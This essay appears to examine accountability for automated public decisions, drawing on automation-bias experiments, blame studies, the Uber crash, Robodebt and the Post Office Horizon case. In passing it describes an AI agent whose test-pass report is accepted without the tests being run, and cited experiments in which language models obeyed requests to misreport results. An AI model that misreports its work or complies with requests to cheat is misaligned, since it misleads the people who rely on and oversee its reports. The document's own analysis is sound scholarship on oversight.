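Two proposals would help victims without finding anyone to blame, and insurance is the simpler one. Matthias notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Danaher suggests social insurance funds for serious harm that nobody anticipated when a decision was handed to a machine.

A compensation fund might charge the benefits office £1 for each notice and pay any claimant who could show that a notice was false and had cost her money. She would not have to prove that anyone was careless. At 6,000 notices a day, the charge would raise about £33 for each of the 180 false ones, which might cover some bank fees but not a lost tenancy. The office would pay the same charge if only 18 notices were false.

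Compulsory insurance could do better, because an insurer can raise the premium after many claims or insist on tests before it offers cover. But an insurer learns about errors mainly from claims. The learning model picked people who tend to pay without complaint, so the office could face very few claims while it took money from people who owed nothing.

Compensation also leaves the model unchanged. Kun argues that the purpose of questioning and sanctioning an organisation is to steer what it does next, and that a forum's verdict should lead to changes in the system. If a fund only checks receipts, its staff don't investigate why the office sent the notice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that liability schemes miss risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm, and that a rich company may find it easier to pay than to change. Matthias seems to share the second concern. In The Irish Times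 (2023), he said that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

This is a reason to give a compensation fund more powers rather than to reject one. If the law let the fund demand test records and publish its findings, the woman would get her money and the office would still have to explain itself.

The other proposal is to make the AI system a legal person, so that a claimant could sue the system itself and be paid from money or insurance held in its name. The European Parliament raised the possibility of "electronic personhood" in a 2017 resolution on robotics. Danaher notes that Christian List has drawn a related comparison between AI systems and groups such as companies, which can themselves bear responsibility.

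Whoever funded the system would have an interest in giving it as little money as possible. If the supplier gave its model £50,000 and false notices caused £3 million of losses, most claimants would get nothing unless they could also sue the supplier. Air Canada's failed defence in its chatbot case suggests how companies might use the new status.

The comparison with companies also fails when someone has to explain a decision. A court can order a company's directors to give evidence, and shareholders can replace them. An AI system has no directors unless the law appoints some, and those people would then have to answer for the system. Making the system a legal person would therefore add little except the ability to hold its own money.

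### Whether anyone can draw the line

The last objection is to drawing any line between human and machine decisions. *AI on the path to good decisions* (2026) argues that human and AI contributions are now so intertwined that accountability rules based on a clear boundary between them are obsolete. People absorb what an AI system suggests and present it as their own. The article proposes one standard of accountability for human and non-human decision-makers.

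Human and automated contributions to a decision often cannot be separated. A caseworker might ask an AI assistant to summarise a claimant's file before discussing the summary with a colleague and writing her reasons in her own words. Neither she nor an investigator could say how much of the decision came from the assistant. This is a serious problem for rules such as Article 22 of the GDPR, which depend on whether a decision was "solely" automated.

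A decision boundary can assign a duty without measuring how much each party contributed to the decision. For example, it can require the caseworker to open the payroll history and confirm the overpayment before she signs. If she signs without opening it, she has failed in her duty, however much the assistant influenced her. Hospitals similarly make a particular nurse count the swabs before a surgeon closes a wound, so they know whose job the count was even if they never learn who left a swab inside.

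It makes sense to hold caseworkers and models to the same standard for the quality of their decisions. If the office would not tolerate false demands in 3 per cent of its caseworkers' decisions, it should not tolerate that rate from a model. Accountability is different because somebody else has to correct a faulty model or switch it off, and the decision boundary has to name that person.

The assignment of responsibility also has to be fair to the people it names. If the office tells a caseworker to check the full payroll history but gives her only 96 seconds for each notice, the office makes her responsible for something she can't control, which is the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid.

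## Whether human reviewers can do what is asked of them

How unfair it is to hold the caseworker responsible depends partly on how many errors she would catch if she had more than 96 seconds. The case-by-case view depends on her catching many. Supporters of institutional accountability doubt that she would, and Ben Green wants agencies to prove that reviewers can catch errors before launching a system. The disagreement is factual, and both sides can point to evidence, though much of it predates the AI systems that reviewers now face.

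### The argument from volume

The most pessimistic prediction comes from Romanchuk and Bondar, who expect review to become a ritual once decisions arrive (at rate G) much faster than reviewers can properly check them (at rate H). In the benefits office, G is about six times H. The caseworkers keep approving notices, but they rely on proxies, or signs that everything is probably in order, such as a green tick beside a notice, instead of reading the payroll history.

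The model comes from software development, where automated checks test each change to a program before a person approves it. The checks can confirm that the program still runs and passes its existing tests, but not that those tests cover the ways the change might fail, or that the change does what anyone wanted. Some proxies are even weaker. For example, an AI agent may report that its tests passed, and the next program in the chain may search the report only for those words, without running the tests.

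Managers worried about mistakes often add more checks. Romanchuk and Bondar think this makes things worse, because extra ticks draw caseworkers away from the payroll history and gradually change the office's habits. New colleagues learn that reviewing a notice means looking at the ticks, and opening the payroll history starts to seem fussy, although everyone still has access to it. H falls even though the staff and their hours stay the same. This can't be seen in the log, because an approval after ten minutes' reading looks the same as one after two seconds.

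Romanchuk and Bondar think that, at this volume, even a conscientious caseworker would have to rely on the ticks. On their account, training caseworkers or urging them to be vigilant would not solve the problem. Psychologists, by contrast, often treat overreliance on automation as a failing in the person.

Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements, and their conclusion follows almost automatically from three assumptions: that a person must approve every decision separately, that nobody answers for decisions in batches, and that the organisation prefers speed to careful review. They also do not define "meaningful" verification in a way that anyone could measure, so a real office would struggle to work out its own H.

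Romanchuk and Bondar's claim about extra checks is also too general. It holds if every notice still goes to a caseworker, but a check can also decide which notices a caseworker sees. If software picked out the 900 notices a day with corrected entries or conflicting records, the twenty caseworkers could spend ten minutes on each. Somebody would then have to answer for the other 5,100 as a group, which is one of three solutions they suggest. The others are to slow the system down until reviewers can keep up, and to let it act openly on its own and make the organisation liable for the results.

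### Experiments with risk scores

Volume can't be the whole explanation if people also review badly when nobody sets them a quota. Before he wrote about oversight policies, Ben Green had tested this with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In 2019 Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, set three requirements for people who make predictions with the help of an algorithm:

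- They should predict more accurately with it than without it.
- They should be able to judge how accurate the algorithm and their own predictions are, and rely on the algorithm accordingly.
- They should not respond to it differently because of someone's race or gender.

Green and Chen recruited people online to assess either criminal defendants awaiting trial or loan applicants, and showed them a risk score in several ways. Nearly every version made their predictions more accurate. But participants could not judge how good the score was in any version, and they did not rely on it more when it performed better. They also showed racial bias in how they used it.

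An earlier experiment by the same pair indicates how large these effects are. Its 554 participants, only some of whom saw a risk score, each estimated how likely 25 defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested again if released. Among defendants for whom neither happened, participants without the score wrongly judged one or the other more likely than not in 17.7 per cent of cases. With the score, the figure fell to 14.8 per cent. The score alone would have been wrong in 10.1 per cent, so participants who saw it improved but would have made fewer of these errors if they had not overruled it. Fewer than a quarter of them did better than the score, and the participants who felt most confident tended to do worst.

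The experiment also measured how far the score moved people's estimates:

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate for a defendant from people who did not see the score, t is the average from people who did, and r is the score. If people who do not see the score put the risk at 30 per cent, people who see it say 42 per cent, and the score is 50 per cent, then I is 12 divided by 20, or 0.6. I is 0 when people ignore the score and 1 when they copy it. The average I was 0.61, so participants gave the score slightly more weight than their own judgement.

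When the score was higher than people's own estimate, its influence was greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). An agency could therefore test a model for racial bias, find none, and still get biased decisions because its staff take the model's warnings more seriously for some people than for others.

Scores can also change what people care about. In an experiment on government loans, participants who saw a risk score became more cautious and awarded 8.3 per cent less aid. If officials reacted the same way, a government might cut its lending without anyone deciding that it should.

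The participants were members of the public, not judges or loan officers, and Green and Chen warn against assuming that professionals would behave the same way. Half of the participants in the earlier experiment finished within 12 minutes, or less than half a minute per defendant. They worked faster than the caseworkers in the benefits office, so the results are weak evidence of what a careful person could do with ten minutes per case.

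### Experiments with officials and professionals

Dutch researchers looked for automation bias by asking participants to assess teachers. Each participant received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, but they followed the algorithm no more than the expert. A second experiment gave the same result. It also found that participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to an often negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, and it also occurred with human advice.

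The 1,345 Dutch civil servants in a similar experiment showed neither tendency. The Netherlands had recently had a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authority relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud. That may have made the participants more cautious, so the result may not hold for officials who have not recently seen such a scandal.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested people who make such decisions at work. They first had 528 volunteers do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The professionals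 earned more if the applicant they picked had done more sums or repaid more money.

About a third of the professionals decided without advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told this last group that following the model could lead them to discriminate.

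The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without advice, they tended to favour women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair model, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. The warning seems to have helped little.

The professionals often rejected the models' advice, though. Even where a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute this behaviour to algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use a system's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. The professionals still failed to filter out the model's prejudice, because their reasons for rejecting advice had little to do with what was wrong with it.

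The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported, at least for quick choices between strangers, but a real recruiter meets the applicants and has to work with whoever she hires. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, which only the institution can give them.

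### Reviewing a language model

All these experiments used scores or short recommendations, and some of the results come from technology that is now outdated. A language model can give a reviewer several paragraphs of reasons, which might help her notice a mistake or persuade her that there isn't one.

A small 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gives some grounds for concern. The researchers gave 44 doctors, all trained in the use of AI, six written cases and let them consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. That group scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 per cent for the group with sound suggestions.

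The errors may have misled the doctors less than this suggests. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, so some of the gap could reflect the first group's lack of that help. But the training clearly did not make the doctors immune to the errors, and a benefits caseworker has probably had less of it.

AI agents pose a different problem, because a reviewer may have to approve dozens of small steps before she can see where they lead. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have stopped approving every step so that they could watch for trouble, which could be a better use of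 their attention. Or they may have come to trust the agent and interrupted for other reasons, such as changing their minds about the task. It isn't possible to tell from these figures, which don't show how many harmful actions the users missed.

Banks and insurers at the Bank of England's roundtables said that agents cast doubt on the whole idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on limiting what a system can do. These firms have a commercial interest in needing fewer reviewers, but they agree with Romanchuk and Bondar at least on volume.

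### The child-welfare screeners

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a mistake in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody phones the county's hotline to report that a child may be at risk, a call worker decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave call workers a tool that condensed hundreds of facts from public records into a score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk families, the screen displayed a "mandatory" flag, and the call worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

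It later emerged that the tool had been miscalculating some scores, mainly because its database queries wrongly returned zeros. The county was open about the fault, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare the score each call worker saw with the score the tool should have shown. An ethics committee would not have allowed researchers to give workers false scores about real children on purpose. The data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

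The workers used the tool but did not simply obey it. They investigated 71 per cent of the families who qualified for a mandatory flag, up from 58 per cent of those who would have qualified before the tool arrived. They investigated 66 per cent of the families shown with the flag, but only 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake.

The workers did better with scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. The visits supported those decisions, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others investigated.

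This is much stronger evidence than a low score in an online game, because trained staff were making decisions that mattered. But it has limits. The workers still followed most of the mistaken flags, though some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared each displayed score with the one the tool should have produced, which does not show whether a child was in danger. Most of the miscalculations were small. The workers corrected for many individual errors, but there is no sign that this led them to the faulty database queries. A benefits caseworker might likewise cancel a dozen false debts without suspecting the matching rule that produced them.

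### What an override rate can't tell

Few institutions learn which of their system's outputs were wrong, so they tend to publish how often staff overrode the system instead. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could receive. Staff could change the category but did so in less than 1 per cent of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff use an algorithm called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend, and they reportedly depart from its result in about 3 per cent of cases.

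Critics often cite such figures as proof that the reviewers do nothing, but a good system would produce a low rate too. The override rate R depends on three things:

R = e × c + (1 − e) × m

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers stop, and m is the share of correct outputs that they stop by mistake. An institution that publishes only R leaves everyone guessing at the other three. Suppose three versions of the benefits office each stop 60 of their 6,000 daily notices, an override rate of 1 per cent:

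| Office | Wrong notices | Wrong notices stopped | Correct notices stopped | False demands sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful caseworkers | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, overstretched caseworkers | 1,200 | 60 | 0 | 1,140 |
| Fairly accurate system, caseworkers who stop notices at random | 180 | 2 | 58 | 178 |

A high override rate proves just as little. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment disagreed with their models constantly without correcting them.

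The time reviewers spend is more informative than the override rate, at least at the extremes. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, but if the figure is right, it is enough to judge that review without an override rate. Longer times are harder to interpret, because a caseworker can keep a notice open for ten minutes while doing something else.

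### Planted errors

A trial with planted errors, like the one the benefits office could run before launch, would distinguish these three offices. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, using software that adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a harmless bag and records whether the screener notices. The benefits office would measure its catch rate, c, directly. It could also measure m by including some notices it had carefully confirmed as correct, so that caseworkers could not get a good result by stopping every notice.

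If the office planted only notices with misspelt names, it would learn nothing about whether caseworkers catch errors involving corrected payroll entries. It would also have to withdraw every planted notice before it reached a claimant. Errors are easier to spot when there are more of them. On a normal day 180 of the 6,000 notices are wrong, so planting 200 in one day would more than double the number and probably make the caseworkers look better at spotting errors than they usually are. Planting ten a day for twenty working days would be a fairer test.

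The result would be good enough to judge the review process but not the individual caseworkers. If they caught 40 of the 200, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 15 and 26 per cent, which is poor. But each caseworker would have seen only about ten planted notices. It would be unfair to discipline one of them for catching only one error when a colleague caught three, because chance could easily explain the difference.

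Planted errors also can't test for faults that nobody has thought of. An office that did not know its model was singling out people who had moved house would not plant such a case. To find those errors, it could take a random sample of approved notices and have experienced staff decide each case again from the original records, without seeing the system's result. That would take longer, but it would estimate e and show which kinds of mistake get past the caseworkers.

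### When reviewers helped

The screeners in Allegheny County had information that the tool lacked. They had heard the call and could open the original records, including the correct family history that the score had counted as zero. In the hiring and lending experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the models only facts that the professionals also saw. The professionals had no further facts to contribute, and they added little except their own preferences. The twenty caseworkers in the benefits office would need to see the payroll history, with any corrections marked, as well as the result of the match.

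They would also need time to read it. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that time to inspect the records probably helped the screeners, as did their freedom to contradict the tool. The screeners left about a third of the flagged families uninvestigated, even though they had to ask a supervisor to do so. The explanations of what helped are informed guesses, because the researchers studied past events and could not change one condition at a time.

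It is less clear whether reviewers need an explanation of each output. The county's tool gave a score with no reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the facts behind the score might have helped workers notice the fault, but that workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. Romanchuk and Bondar see the same danger in every added tick. An office could test this fairly cheaply by showing explanations to half of its caseworkers and comparing how many planted errors each half caught.

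Feedback would probably help too, though the evidence for it is thinner. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. A caseworker who approves a notice seldom hears what happened afterward. If the office told her about every successful appeal against a notice she had approved, she might learn to recognize false debts, though she would still hear nothing about claimants who paid without appealing.

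The screeners had also learned to assess calls before the tool existed, an advantage that is harder to preserve. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired afterwards would do as well. The benefits office will face the same problem once its older caseworkers retire. It could have new staff settle some files from the original records before they see the system's result. If all twenty caseworkers did this for an hour a day, at ten minutes a file, the office would lose 120 of the 960 proper checks it can manage a day.

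## Whether naming a responsible person changes conduct, and who is blamed in practice

A caseworker can have the payroll history on her screen and ten minutes to read it, and still approve the notice without looking. People who want a named person responsible for every decision expect her to check more carefully if she knows that somebody will ask her about it later. Critics suspect that naming her does little until something goes wrong, and then everyone knows whom to blame. Researchers have tested both ideas, usually in separate experiments and often on students.

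### Telling reviewers that they will have to explain

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias in the 1990s with a simple flight simulator. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate.

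In six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt. Students who had the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. In another six events the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. They did so even though they guessed, on average, that its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, below the true figure of 94. Overall, students with the aid gave 89 correct responses, compared with 84 for those without it, so removing it would not clearly have improved their performance.

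In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students doing a similar task that they would have to explain their results afterwards. Students who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for narrower things, such as speed or how closely they tracked the target, did not help in the same way.

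If the manager at the benefits office asks each caseworker whether she cleared her 300 notices, the caseworker is accountable for clearing them rather than for getting them right. To hold her accountable for accuracy, the manager would have to ask about the notices she got wrong.

Other experiments are less consistent. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, but the difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar test on pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, and making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the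 automation more. But that result came from a later analysis, and conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check their instruments more, without one causing the other. Pilots also already answer for their passengers' lives, so an interview with a researcher may not make them feel much more accountable.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked participants to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard that made mistakes. One group received only general information about the system, another learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. The error warning led people to check more, and people who checked more chose better applicants. The responsibility message did not increase checking. Telling people that they are responsible for a decision is weaker than telling them that they will have to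 justify it to someone. This may explain why the result differs from Skitka's, although the tasks also differed.

The effect of accountability may also depend on whether an authority figure is present. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) points out that a researcher filled that role in the earlier experiments on automation. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner, telling half to expect an interview and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in the resources they shared and the two players' scores, three of the eleven measures. Wilkins calls this inconclusive. People who think nobody is recording a game may also care less about it.

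Wilkins also cites a 1999 review that found accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and when they do not know what their audience wants to hear. The caseworkers know what their manager wants to hear, so they would probably work more carefully if they answered to an auditor with no stake in the daily total.

### Instructions that leave room to cheat

Whoever sets up an automated system also decides how explicitly to instruct it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vague instructions make dishonesty easier. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so anyone could cheat by reporting a higher number. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three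 ways. In the second study, of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were nearly the same as in the first.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | About 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
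| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" cannot avoid seeing that they are cheating, but someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say how the machine should make the money. This does not fully explain the results in the table, because honesty also fell by about 20 points when participants had to spell out every report, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

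Participants could earn at most 60 cents and nobody was going to question them, so the experiment is about self-image more than accountability to a forum. It is still relevant to deciding what a named person should have to approve. An agency head who tells a supplier to "maximise recoveries" may get false demands that she would never have ordered in writing. If she had to sign the matching rules themselves, she would at least know what she was approving.

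A human assistant can also refuse, so an office that automates a task loses whatever resistance its clerks would have offered. In a later part of the research, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 others acted as their human agents. When the instructions asked for full cheating, human agents obeyed in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases across the die game and a tax game, although refusing cost them money. In the die game, three of the four language models tested obeyed 98 per cent of the time and the fourth 79 per cent. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions was the most effective way to reduce this. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which have since been replaced, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems, while the human figures are less likely to date.

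### What happened under the senior managers regime

British banks have had named accountability since 2016, so they should provide better evidence than joystick experiments with students. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. The FCA's 2019 review of the banking sector also found that firms took the regime seriously, but that many could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

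The survey figure is weak evidence. Firms were answering their own regulator, and the managers best placed to answer were those whose behaviour was supposed to have improved. A firm that had spent millions on new responsibility maps was also unlikely to report that they had made no difference. The regime applied to every bank at once, so there was no similar group of banks outside it for comparison, and it began amid other reforms and very large fines for earlier misconduct. A better test would examine whether customers' experiences, such as mis-sold products or upheld complaints, changed in the parts of a firm where responsibility had become clearer.

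Regulators have sanctioned very few people under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. They later banned him and fined him again for allowing Barclays to mislead the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal set the second fine at £1.1 million in 2025. When the PRA fined TSB's Carlos Abarca in 2023, commentators described him as only the second senior manager fined under the regime. Of these cases, only Abarca's concerned how a manager oversaw a computer system.

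A low number of enforcement cases could mean that the regime is working, because managers who take reasonable steps do not face action, or that regulators find cases too slow or too hard to prove. The regime has clearly produced documents that name people, and it has probably made some of them ask more questions, but nobody has shown how much harm it has prevented.

### Who gets punished in the laboratory

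Experiments on blame suggest why a senior person might welcome a subordinate's name on a decision. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher put people into groups of four. One player could split money fairly, with five points each, or unfairly, with nine points each for herself and a second player and one each for the other two. She could also pass the choice to the second player, who had the same incentive to split unfairly. The two players who stood to lose could then pay to punish either of the others.

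In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, when the first player delegated the decision and the second player made the unfair choice, much of the punishment shifted to the second player. Avoiding punishment was therefore a strong motive for delegating. Bartling and Fischbacher also found that a measure of who was responsible for the outcome predicted punishment better than measures based only on how unequal the payoffs were.

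People sometimes punish an intermediary who had no power to prevent an unfair outcome. In Oexl and Grossman (2013), a first player could delegate a choice to an intermediary whose two options were both unfair, so he could not help the losers. They punished him more than they punished a bystander in his position when the first player chose directly, and they punished the first player less. The extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary only triggered a random draw between the two outcomes. The caseworker with 96 seconds closely resembles the intermediary who chose, because she appears to decide and a claimant who sees her name on the notice cannot know how little choice she had.

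This kind of blame-shifting has limits. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott let a spokesperson announce an unfair decision that someone else had made. Where there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily than when the decision maker announced it herself. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news. Sending a junior official to read out a bad decision may therefore fail to protect the minister. In all three experiments, however, the punishers could see who had done what, which a benefits claimant usually can't.

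Awad and colleagues asked people to allocate blame for crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of the car (*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, 2020). When only one of them had made an error, people blamed that one more, but when both had, people blamed the machine less. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, thinks the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology and therefore the manufacturer, so regulators may need to set safety rules (*Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Max Planck Institute for Human Development).

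These were judgements about imagined crashes, and real juries hear far more evidence. But prosecutors had to make the same kind of judgement about a real crash in Arizona.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article about aviation and nuclear accidents, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

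On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator behind the wheel, was responsible for watching the road and taking over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

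They also found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving, and relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. A few months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

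The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and no Uber executive faced charges.

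Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea, because she had a steering wheel and a brake and was looking at a phone. But attention wanders when people watch a machine that nearly always works, as Uber could have learned from decades of research on pilots. The company chose to have one operator, no emergency braking and little supervision, and those choices affected every car in its fleet, but only Vasquez was criminally prosecuted.

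### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, which critics called Robodebt, to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it.

The system used income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year or for a job. The system spread that total evenly over the period and compared the average with what the person had reported.

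Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. She earned nothing in the second half, so she owes nothing. But the system divides her annual earnings of A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits. It calculates that each benefit payment was A$400 too high and sends her a debt of A$5,200.

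Officials had used averaging before, but a compliance officer usually examined the mismatch first and could require an employer to produce payslips. The new scheme removed most of that work. The department sent the recipient a letter directing her to a website to confirm or correct the figures. If she didn't respond, or couldn't find payslips from five years earlier, the system used the average. In effect, the department had moved the job of checking to recipients, who lacked its powers to obtain the evidence. Officials had previously started about 20,000 reviews a year, and the automated scheme could start that many in a week.

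Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that debts calculated this way did not fit the legislation. In February 2015 a briefing to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, mentioned that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later said no new law was needed and did not explain the averaging.

Hill calls this loss of caveats "qualification attrition". Sending ministers longer reports would not necessarily help, because a long report can bury an important caveat that a one-page summary could keep. Hill is mainly concerned with how this happens among honest people who each do competent work, but the royal commission into Robodebt, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, did not think that was all that had happened.

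Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared, and that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It also found that another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Morrison and Tudge rejected the findings against them.

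People lower down had noticed problems with the scheme. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in 2017 that it was raising false debts, but they did not act. A former deputy secretary at Social Services told the commission that she had come to understand the legal problem but had lacked the courage to act on it. In 2018 a law firm advised the department in a draft that averaging was probably unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

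By the time the government ended the scheme, it had raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of that. The government refunded the money and, in September 2025, agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Consequences for individuals have been slow and mostly mild:

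- Campbell resigned from a senior defence post in July 2023, after the government had suspended her without pay.
- In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. It named only Campbell and another former department head, Renée Leon, and could not penalise either because both had left the service. Penalties for those still employed stopped short of dismissal.
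- The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate the six people whom Holmes had referred to it. An official inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest, and in February 2025 it agreed to investigate after all. It had published no findings about them by the end of that year.

Taxpayers have therefore paid far more for Robodebt than anyone who designed or defended it. The long delay also protected people, because officials retire and ministers leave parliament. If a forum can discipline someone only while she is still in the job, she has a reason to leave before it reports.

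### The presumption that the computer was right

More than 900 people who ran British post offices were convicted of crimes after an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them itself. Postmasters were formally accountable for their branch's cash, and many paid shortfalls from their own savings, but they could not see the records that would have shown whether Horizon was wrong.

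A rule of evidence made the postmasters' position worse. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it impractical. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence otherwise. That presumption is sensible for speedometers and clocks, because most work and a defendant can have them tested. To challenge Horizon's records, a postmaster would have needed error logs from Fujitsu, which had built the system, but she could not request logs she didn't know existed.

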